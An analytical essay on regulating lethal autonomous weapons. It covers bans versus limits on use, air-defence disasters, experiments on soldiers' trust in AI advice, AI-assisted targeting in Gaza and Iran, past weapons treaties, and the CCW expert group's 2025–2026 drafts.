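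Political leaders have a duty to go to war only as a last resort. A president who invades a neighbour before trying diplomacy violates that duty whatever weapons are used, so the president is at fault. New weapons may also change warfare so much that the number of wars before their introduction cannot be meaningfully compared with the number after.

These replies are convincing against anyone who claims to have calculated that autonomous weapons will make war worse overall, but less so against the prediction itself. If a weapon makes wrongful wars more tempting, others have a reason to restrict it, even though the leader who starts one is to blame.

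But the prediction is incomplete, because lower losses also help states that fight for good reasons. A small country that can defend itself without losing many soldiers is harder to conquer and may be less likely to be attacked. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also does not support the prediction, since Russia sent large numbers of its own soldiers and accepted heavy losses.

### From predicted use to limits on possession

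These concerns are all about likely use. People who raise them accept that a careful army could use autonomous weapons well, but predict that others will not, or that careful armies will stop being careful when they compete. This raises the question of why the remedy should be a limit on making or owning the weapons, when the harm comes from using them.

Whether autonomous weapons make harmful use likely depends on people who act in bad faith. Wood leaves them out of the discussion because they would ignore any rule. Advocates of a ban argue instead that if some users will ignore every rule about where and when to launch a weapon, the only way to stop them is to keep them from getting it, which means placing duties on the manufacturers, exporters and governments that do obey rules.

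The risk of a massacre depends heavily on the number of owners, even if no individual owner becomes more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one owner in a thousand would use a swarm for a massacre. The chance that at least one owner would do so is about 1 per cent with ten owners and about 63 per cent with a thousand. A rule that every decent owner follows would barely change this result.

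Limits on possession are harder to define for autonomy than for most weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely piloted drone may differ from an autonomous one by little more than a checkbox on a screen. Inspectors could not see the setting from outside, and the owner could change it back within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer are strong critics of the technology and want a comprehensive ban, but they propose a rule about deployment and use, because the same drone can be lawful or unlawful to operate depending on its settings. They describe the ban as a prohibition of a "defined military practice", not of a technology or a stockpile. They suggest that states install tamper-resistant recorders in their weapons, so that investigators could later check whether a person had controlled a suspicious attack.

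### Ordinary weapons and people who ignore bans

The argument might seem to condemn too many other weapons. Rifles are cheap, spread easily and often end up with murderers. Artillery and bombers let soldiers kill from a safe distance, and Horowitz notes that people once had the same fear that both would make war too "easy".

Advocates can reply that autonomous weapons are easy to obtain and also let a few people kill many, features that ordinary weapons have only separately. Rifles are cheap, but one person cannot aim and fire thousands of them at once, as Breaking Defense (2019) notes in an article about Russell's views. Few groups could ever obtain a nuclear missile, which can kill the population of a city.

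This reply does not justify banning every autonomous weapon. Russell leaves out missile defences because their targets are not people. He also describes a compromise that he discussed in 2019 with a group of supporters and opponents of a ban. It would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. States could keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft but would give up the small anti-personnel drones that are easiest to use in huge numbers.

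The compromise fits the worry about scale much better than a total ban does, but would do little to prevent escalation between larger systems. Russell considers it better than nothing, but he fears that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

Others object that a ban would restrain only those who obey it. The engineer Robert Marks argues in Mind Matters that treaties are useful only "among the honorable". The Cipher Brief points out that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons despite widespread horror at them. A writer for Lawfare considers small autonomous weapons inevitable because they would not be difficult to mass-produce.

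Russell accepts that no treaty could stop people from building a few lethal drones. Breaking Defense reports that he thinks the real obstacle to a massacre is mass-producing them. A treaty would prevent companies from openly making millions, and inspectors like those who enforce the chemical weapons ban could look for secret factories. Without a treaty, swarms might become as easy to obtain as assault rifles.

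A ban can also create a stigma that discourages states from cheating or looking for exceptions. Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked fairly well partly because they are morally simple. States may also support a ban out of self-interest. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that such a cheap means of mass killing would make the United States less secure. A state with an expensive army has a similar reason not to help develop a cheap weapon that could defeat that army.

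Supply controls are a good way to prevent attacks by a million drones, but not attacks by a dozen. They have also become harder to apply since Russell proposed them. Both armies in Ukraine now depend on small, remotely piloted drones, so the factories that a treaty was supposed to prevent already exist, and new software could make much of their output autonomous. Inspectors could more easily enforce a limit on all small armed drones, but armies would then have to give up the piloted ones too.

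## How human control works in practice

Most critics worry less about piloted drones than about autonomous ones because a person decides on each attack. But that person may have only seconds to decide, or may know only what a computer displays about the target. Air-defence crews have worked under such conditions for decades, and their mistakes help show how much control they have.

### What air-defence crews knew

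Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control*, from short-range guns on ships to interceptors for ballistic missiles. They relied on public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, official factsheets and press reports. In automatic mode, five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, and Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten. An operator chooses when to switch on automatic mode but then has little time to consider any particular target.

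Bode and Watts also examined four cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the weapon identifies targets, where it tends to fail, and what is happening around them, and can question the machine's output.

| Incident | Weapon | Deaths | Time to decide | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
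| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on a US cruiser | 290 | About four minutes | A correct reading of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending |
| US Navy F-18 and British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot, US Army | 3 | About one minute (Tornado) | Knowledge that the software could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk, fired from separatist-held Ukraine | 298 | Unknown | Probably any data on civilian flights |
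| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor-M1, Iran | 176 | About ten seconds | A picture of the wider air traffic, and contact with superiors |

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had the most time to decide of any crew whose timing is known. They were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. An Iraqi missile attack on another American ship had killed 37 sailors the year before, and the navy had since given captains more freedom to fire. The Aegis system automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain then heard that the unknown aircraft was descending. The Aegis display showed it climbing, but a senior officer who could have checked did not. The USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire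 because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much. The US Army used it in automatic mode, which left operators little more than a veto, and trained them to rely on the software. It had also reduced crews' training and experience since the 1991 Gulf War. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The aircraft met the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered models from around the world rather than those Iraq had. It also failed to answer the Patriot's electronic "friend or foe" query. The army already knew that both checks were unreliable, but it treated the classification errors as a software problem that a technical fix would soon solve, and did not properly warn its crews. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign hit friendly aircraft. Bode and Huelss (2021),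 in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, conclude that the operators were formally part of the decision but lacked the information to question the system competently.

The four cases are strong evidence that a person's presence does not guarantee control. They are much weaker evidence of how often control fails, because Bode and Watts chose well-known disasters. There is no comparable list of occasions when an operator spotted an error and held fire, as the captain of the Sides did. Automation was not always the main cause, either. After the 2020 disaster, an Iranian general said that an air-defence operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The crew were probably operating the weapon manually, because the two fly too differently for the software to have confused them.

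Bode and Watts also argue that decades of upgrades to air-defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use, have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. They think this change has quietly set a standard for how little an operator needs to do, while diplomats are still debating what the standard should be.

The American response to the two disasters partly supports this claim. After 1988, the navy spent seven years studying how crews use Aegis and redesigned the displays to remove obvious sources of error. After 2003, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing. According to John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system for many years, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. Crews also got slightly longer training, but its content changed little.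 The armed forces could correct some of the faults, but restoring a real human decision meant giving up much of what Patriot was for.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may accept wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Researchers sometimes disagree about which one a case illustrates. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the USS Vincennes case as one of aversion, in which the crew overruled a system that had correctly identified an airliner. But the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts report it, found that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type. The correct information that the crew ignored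 was about the aircraft's altitude.

Earlier research gave reason to worry about overtrust. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people trust a robot's advice when telling enemy fighters from civilians, and found no difference between a robot that was physically present and one on a screen. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more overtrust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, so a more reliable system can make its users less alert.

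In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at ten images of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

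In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

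Kahn and colleagues credit military education for some of this, though they cannot prove it. The public took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. They also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials, meaning that the AI was right and the cadet did not switch. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which would give about 524 trials, and the analysis covers 516.

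Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran a larger study with a more realistic task for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was especially marked when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

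This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But the study compared trust in software with trust in a colleague, and someone who trusts the software less may still approve too many of its targets. One reader of Schneier's blog also wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching.

In a third study, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers short videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to shoot only if the person showed hostile intent. Some videos had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw in the videos rather than on the labels. With so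 few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and its result may not apply to an officer who cannot see the target and has only the software's description of it.

All three studies measured decisions in a short exercise. None reproduced weeks of work with a system that is nearly always right, or a commander waiting for more targets. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, making it less reliable than any system an army would want to keep. The studies therefore suggest that automation bias is less inevitable than many critics assume, but they do not rule it out in the conditions where it would be most dangerous.

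### Recommended targets in Gaza

Decision-support software only recommends targets, but it can still do much of the selection. In Gaza, Israel has used several such programs, including Gospel and Lavender. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group as a percentage, which allows the army to quickly produce a large number of potential human targets.

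The best-known claim about Lavender is that officers approved its targets in as little as 20 seconds each. It comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The investigation also reported that the software marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer could review all of them in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

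Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders would accept. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says a basic principle of the Israeli army is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it also lists automation bias as a challenge. This principle doesn't rule out such short reviews, because a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds.

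How long officers usually spent on each target is disputed, and there is no reliable public figure for how many recommendations they rejected. An approval rate alone would show little about how well they caught mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 50 and an officer who rejects 50 at random both approve 95 per cent, but the second catches only two or three of the mistakes on average.

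The NZ Herald also reports that several Israeli officers feared the software's speed was hiding its flaws, and that reports to senior leaders omitted how the intelligence had been obtained. If that is right, it is a serious failure of control, however long each review took. The West Point cadets adjusted their trust according to how well an adviser had been tested, but a commander who does not know where a recommendation came from cannot do the same.

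### Faster targeting and the war against Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in exercises before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The often-repeated rate of 80 targets an hour is one officer's estimate of what was possible, not a rate measured in combat. In a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, a targeting officer in the same corps estimated that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which would reduce the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

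In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, who cite Bloomberg for this, consider such software a key reason the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, publicly described AI tools that reduce hours of work to seconds, and wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". There is little doubt that AI sped up the targeting, and official policy was that people approved the strikes, but this does not establish how carefully they did so.

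The most serious allegation concerns an attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school that killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. According to some reports, AI may have helped choose the target and may have relied on old satellite images from when there was a military facility near the site. The Pentagon told CNN it was investigating. An outdated image could also mislead a human analyst, so the error would not by itself prove that AI was to blame. Investigators would need to establish who or what proposed the target, which images the reviewers saw, and how long they had to check them. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* urges governments to ask similar questions about how these systems affect what commanders see and how quickly they act.

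### When a person in the loop has less control

Wood argues that decision-support software can undermine human control more than an autonomous weapon does, even though it keeps a person in the loop. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about possible targets, bystanders and limits, knowing that nobody may be able to correct a mistake after launch. The user of decision-support software starts from its recommendation. People who believe that the software's judgments are better than their own may come to approve all its recommendations. Wood says that people who defer to such "will-offloading" software "are not meaningfully controlling anything".

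One officer might spend a day choosing an empty stretch of front for an autonomous anti-tank weapon, while another approves 80 recommended targets in an hour. The first officer never sees the individual tanks but has probably thought harder about what the weapon might hit.

The comparison between autonomous weapons and decision-support software is not entirely fair. Wood assumes that people who use autonomous weapons act in good faith, and counts a weapon as under control only if its user is competent, but stresses the biases of people who use the software. Users of autonomous weapons can också be careless, as when a tired officer launches one with its default settings, and a careful officer can reject the software's recommendation. Wood accepts that whether software biases its users depends heavily on design and training. The two technologies can also be used together. If software recommends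 the area that an autonomous weapon should search, the officer may leave to the software the judgement that was supposed to keep the weapon under control.

Wood's point about the order of events is more persuasive, and the West Point experiment may support it. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which could be one reason so few followed it when it was wrong. Armies could copy this procedure by having analysts assess the evidence before they see the software's conclusion. This would take time and would work only if the analysts had evidence to assess. When software has picked one person out of a large population, there may be no earlier human judgement to compare with its score.

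### Bad employment or built-in pressure

People who think the main problem is how armed forces use these systems can point to the Patriot crews' poor training and the cadets' relatively good judgement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks likewise blames institutions rather than software, arguing that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and the way armies evaluate officers determine whether those officers treat judgement as a duty or a source of delay. On this view, armies could correct the problem by training people better, giving them more time and rewarding them for saying no.

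The same article identifies the danger that software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice to make. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Reviewing a list more carefully will not reveal what the software left off it, and none of the three experiments tested for such omissions.

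Others think that the systems themselves weaken human judgement. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that a weapon shapes what its users pay attention to, what they want to achieve and what they think is justified. Schwarz therefore rejects the common view that technology is a neutral tool. People who work with AI-based targeting can take in only part of the information, cannot follow how the software reached its result, and have little time to think. Schwarz argues that they gradually adopt the software's priorities of speed and efficiency, which leaves less room for moral judgement.

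One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles that aims to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The software displays a list of "objects of interest", and a soldier decides whether to fire. The army compares the software to an extra soldier in the tank. Schwarz instead sees the soldier deciding whether to fire as one part of a larger system that has already shaped the decision.

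The experiments count against a strong version of this argument, since many participants resisted the machine's advice. But the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Schwarz describes what happens to people who routinely work inside such systems. Nobody has yet tested for that effect over months of use.

Opacity and speed are also separate problems. Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is only "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". This goes too far if the officer can see the underlying intelligence. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which suggests that designers can make some systems less opaque. But an officer may still be unable to tell why the software gave one piece of information more weight than another.

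Missile defence crews have to decide quickly because an incoming missile could kill them within minutes. Most strikes on buildings can wait, so when officers spend 45 seconds reviewing each target, it is usually because commanders want many strikes quickly. In those cases the pace results from how the system is used, although the software makes it possible.

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that this new capacity is dangerous even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day, which is more than 180 times the rate. An army that attacked them all could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. If it had the same number of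 reviewers as before, they would have less than one per cent of the previous time for each target.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

The wartime evidence cannot separate these explanations, because the armies that adopted the software also wanted to attack much faster. A controlled experiment could separate them. Officers would review the 1,000 recommendations from the earlier example, without knowing that 50 were wrong. Some would have 45 seconds for each and others ten minutes, and some would receive much better training. Half would see each recommendation before assessing the evidence, and half afterwards. Other officers would review the same cases under the same conditions, but with recommendations from human analysts.

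An experiment could test whether well-trained officers with enough time catch as many of the software's mistakes as they do of the analysts'. If they did, poor use of the software would better explain failures in the field. If they still caught clearly fewer of the software's mistakes, something about the software would be weakening their judgement even under good conditions. The experiment would have to run for weeks, since people may become less alert as they get used to a system that is usually right.

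Such a result would not settle whether armies would maintain good conditions in a war. If commanders regularly cut review times once software gave them more targets, the objection would become about likely use, because careful use would be possible but improbable. Researchers could test this by comparing similar units that received the software at different times and checking whether review times fell and mistaken strikes rose after it arrived. Shereshevsky raises the related and still open question of whether a state fighting a bitter enemy in a city would cause much less destruction without the software, or would attack as many targets as its analysts could find.

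## Rules on weapons and rules on their use

States have long faced weapons that armies could use carefully but might not. They have usually regulated the use of such weapons when they expected armies to keep to limits, and many states banned them after losing that confidence. Treaties on blinding lasers, incendiary weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions show these choices, and diplomats working on autonomous weapons have borrowed some of their wording.

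### Four weapons and four treaties

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes closest to treating a weapon as wrong in itself. It forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these occasionally blind someone, as long as they take feasible precautions. Requiring responsible use was not much of an alternative for the forbidden kind, because whenever such a laser works, it causes the permanent blindness that critics object to. These lasers were also easier to ban because few armies had come to depend on them. Formally, though, the protocol restricts only use and transfer, and does not mention development, production or stockpiling.

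The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons allows their use within limits. It bans dropping them from aircraft onto targets among civilians. Ground forces may fire them at such targets only if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The protocol does not protect soldiers from burns. It covers only weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it excludes white phosphorus shells designed to make smoke, although the phosphorus causes the same injuries. A rule on use can therefore fail because of how it defines the weapon.

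When the United States joined this protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Heller's comparative test for autonomous weapons relies on similar reasoning, but Heller would make the attacker prove that judgement.

States first tried to limit how anti-personnel mines were used. A CCW protocol, tightened in 1996, required armies either to fence, mark and monitor their minefields or to use mines that disabled themselves. At least 90 per cent of the self-disabling mines had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. These limits on area and time are similar to those Wood proposes for autonomous weapons. A year later many states gave up on these limits and agreed never to use, develop, produce, stockpile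 or transfer anti-personnel mines.

Supporters of a ban on mines wanted it mainly because of how armies had used them. A 1996 study for the ICRC reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that even professional armies had great difficulty using mines as law and doctrine required. Soldiers under fire do not stop to map the mines they lay, and the fences around minefields fall down. The study also found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war, so it seemed that armies would lose little by giving them up.

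A cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area, and those that fail to explode act like mines. Some governments wanted to keep the more reliable models. The best known was the Israeli-designed M85, whose bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism and an advertised failure rate of about 1 per cent. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers who examined M85 strike sites put the rate nearer 10 per cent. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions then banned the M85 along with the cruder models.

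The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can disable itself electronically, and "is designed to detect and engage a single target object". The exemption covers the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. These submunitions arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The drafters treated the ability to select a target as a safeguard, because older bomblets exploded wherever they fell.

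| Weapon | What the treaty forbids | What it allows | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons (1980) | Attacks on civilians, and most attacks on military targets among them | Use against soldiers elsewhere | States thought that keeping the weapons away from civilians would be enough |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer | Lasers with other purposes | The intended injury was itself unacceptable |
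| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Mines for vehicles, and mines that a soldier sets off | Armies had rarely kept to the limits |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer | A few large submunitions that each find a target | The weapons failed far more often in war than in tests |

Two of these bans followed decades of casualties. Autonomous weapons used against people have no comparable record yet, so supporters of an early ban have to rely on predictions of harm or on the view that killing by machine is wrong in itself. The laser protocol shows that states can act before a weapon is widespread, but in that case they agreed on why blinding people was wrong, and there is no such agreement on whether being killed by a machine violates a soldier's dignity.

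### Five countries leave the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in a joint statement that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend themselves. Russia never joined the mine ban and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

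The five governments promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, spoke of using mines responsibly. None of the governments argued that mines had become harmless, so they have returned to the position that most of the treaty's members rejected in 1997. Their plans are more credible than many earlier ones, because an army preparing a frontier in peacetime has time to fence and map its minefields. But the ICRC's study covered what happens once fighting starts, and nobody can yet test these promises in those conditions.

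The withdrawals are better evidence of how durable bans are. A party may leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which could not leave for this reason, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. About 160 states remain members, so the ban has not collapsed, but the states that left are among those with the most reason to expect a land war. Many armies already consider autonomous drones more useful than armies in the 1990s considered mines, so a ban on these drones would face this kind of pressure from the start.

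### What the CCW draft limits

The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS combined rules of both kinds. The table sorts its main clauses.

| Clause | What it limits | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilians, and follow distinction, proportionality and precautions | Use | These duties apply to an attacker with any weapon |
| Restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements | Use | People set these limits for each operation |
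| Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Weapon | Engineers have to build this in |
| Ensure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it disables or destroys itself | Weapon | The system needs the mechanism before any mission |
| Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used in compliance with the law | Weapon | A state could breach this without firing a shot |
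| Do not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use | Mixed | It prohibits an act because of what the weapon is |
| Do not use systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances | Mixed | The answer depends on the weapon and the place |
| Review whether the law would prohibit a system's use in some or all circumstances | Mixed | Reviewers examine the weapon by imagining its uses |

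The clause on effects is probably the most useful of the mixed ones. The loitering munition that searches a town for two hours would very likely breach it, because its users cannot foresee which vehicles will match the target profile. The same munition might comply over an empty plain. The clause does not require anyone to decide whether the munition is a bad weapon in general.

By contrast, the clause on making and stockpiling would have covered very few designs, since almost any weapon has some lawful use. The clause mattered more as a precedent, because it extended the rules beyond the battlefield to factories and arms sales. Its drafters seem to have modeled it on the mine and cluster munition treaties. States could have kept a minimum number of forbidden systems for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards.

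The chair dropped the clause from the revised draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate, Cuba objected that most delegations had supported the clause. New Zealand thought it could have been kept in a less prescriptive form. The Philippines regretted the deletion but accepted the reasons for it. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia had earlier been willing to keep the clause if a future instrument spelled out the exceptions for countermeasures.

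Without this clause, a state could build an autonomous weapon that it would never be allowed to use. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, which makes this less likely but does not prohibit production. The laser protocol does not prohibit production either, though it does ban transfers.

### What else changed before September

The restriction to military objects had been removed even earlier. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objects that the July draft no longer confined autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. That draft also required the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By 3 September, Chile was protesting that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three requirements.

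States pointed out more gaps a week later at a meeting to prepare the November conference. In the United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed matters that were missing from the adopted report and needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters, and the details of testing. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on control. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

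Several of these losses concern the weapon's design. A system that can rewrite its own mission could exceed the limits its users set, so rules on use depend on some of the deleted or unfinished rules on weapons.

The definition also changed. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The final report refers to components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the new wording may cover far more. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the data, but the two may well operate together. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

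Sari's harder example is a network of sensors, software and launchers. One sensor might find a target, another might confirm it, and any of several launchers might fire, and these roles could change from attack to attack. Nobody could say in advance exactly what "the weapon" was, so even a rule on weapons would depend on how a force had connected its equipment at the time. The definition also leaves targeting software like that used in Gaza outside the rules, as SIPRI pointed out about an earlier draft.

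Most supporters of a treaty accepted the report despite the deletions. Shortly before the group adopted the compromise, Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and said it fell well short of Norway's hopes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as omitting much of the group's progress but providing a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report is not binding, and according to a UN transcript, Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that even clauses containing the word "must" created no new obligations.

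### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In the December text, this phrase describes what states need in order to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The amount of control required therefore depends on the legal risk, which is lower for a ship's missile defence at sea than for a munition used over a town.

The December text lists ways to provide this control. A responsible chain of command has to operate the weapon, and a human has to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify and engage targets. Those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting targets, time, place and the number of attacks. The other measures cover deactivating the weapon, changing its mission and restricting it to military objects. Boulanin and colleagues recommend a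 similar mix of measures, but they usually want someone to supervise the weapon as well. The December text does not require supervision, and it allows a self-destruct mechanism instead of a person who can switch the weapon off.

The phrase has also lost force. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a draft from November 2024 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operated without context-appropriate human control. A year later, the wording was that control "is needed" and that states "should ensure" it, which made lack of control a problem for states to manage rather than a reason to prohibit a system.

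The group also had to decide how late a person must be involved. For a consultation in May 2025, the chair asked what the phrase meant, including whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The final report apparently allows this, since Italy described its version of control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". An officer who limits the area and time of an attack and then launches the weapon could therefore qualify. Someone who approved the weapon's software years earlier might also claim to exercise indirect control, which is much harder to accept. The limits on each operation are needed to rule that out.

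By September 2026, delegates were calling the requirement "control and human judgment". Read literally, the phrase applies "human" only to judgment, so a control system might provide the control. But France and Italy understood it to mean that humans exercise control. Turkey read it more narrowly, saying that it sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control. The United States praised the paragraphs containing the phrase as an important advance. States with very different policies evidently accept the phrase, largely because it leaves open what each must do.

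### What the ICRC and the campaigners want to add

The ICRC wants two more rules. The first would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

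The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could reliably spare civilians or soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. It is also concerned that police forces may want these weapons if companies develop them, although human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. Most of these concerns are about likely use, but the ICRC's remedy is to ban the weapon, as states did with mines. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog in December after the Review Conference, repeats the call for a specific prohibition.

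The ICRC illustrates the rule on objects with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. Unlike a tank, which remains a military target, the bus is one only while the soldiers are on board, and a weapon launched during that time may not detect that they have got off.

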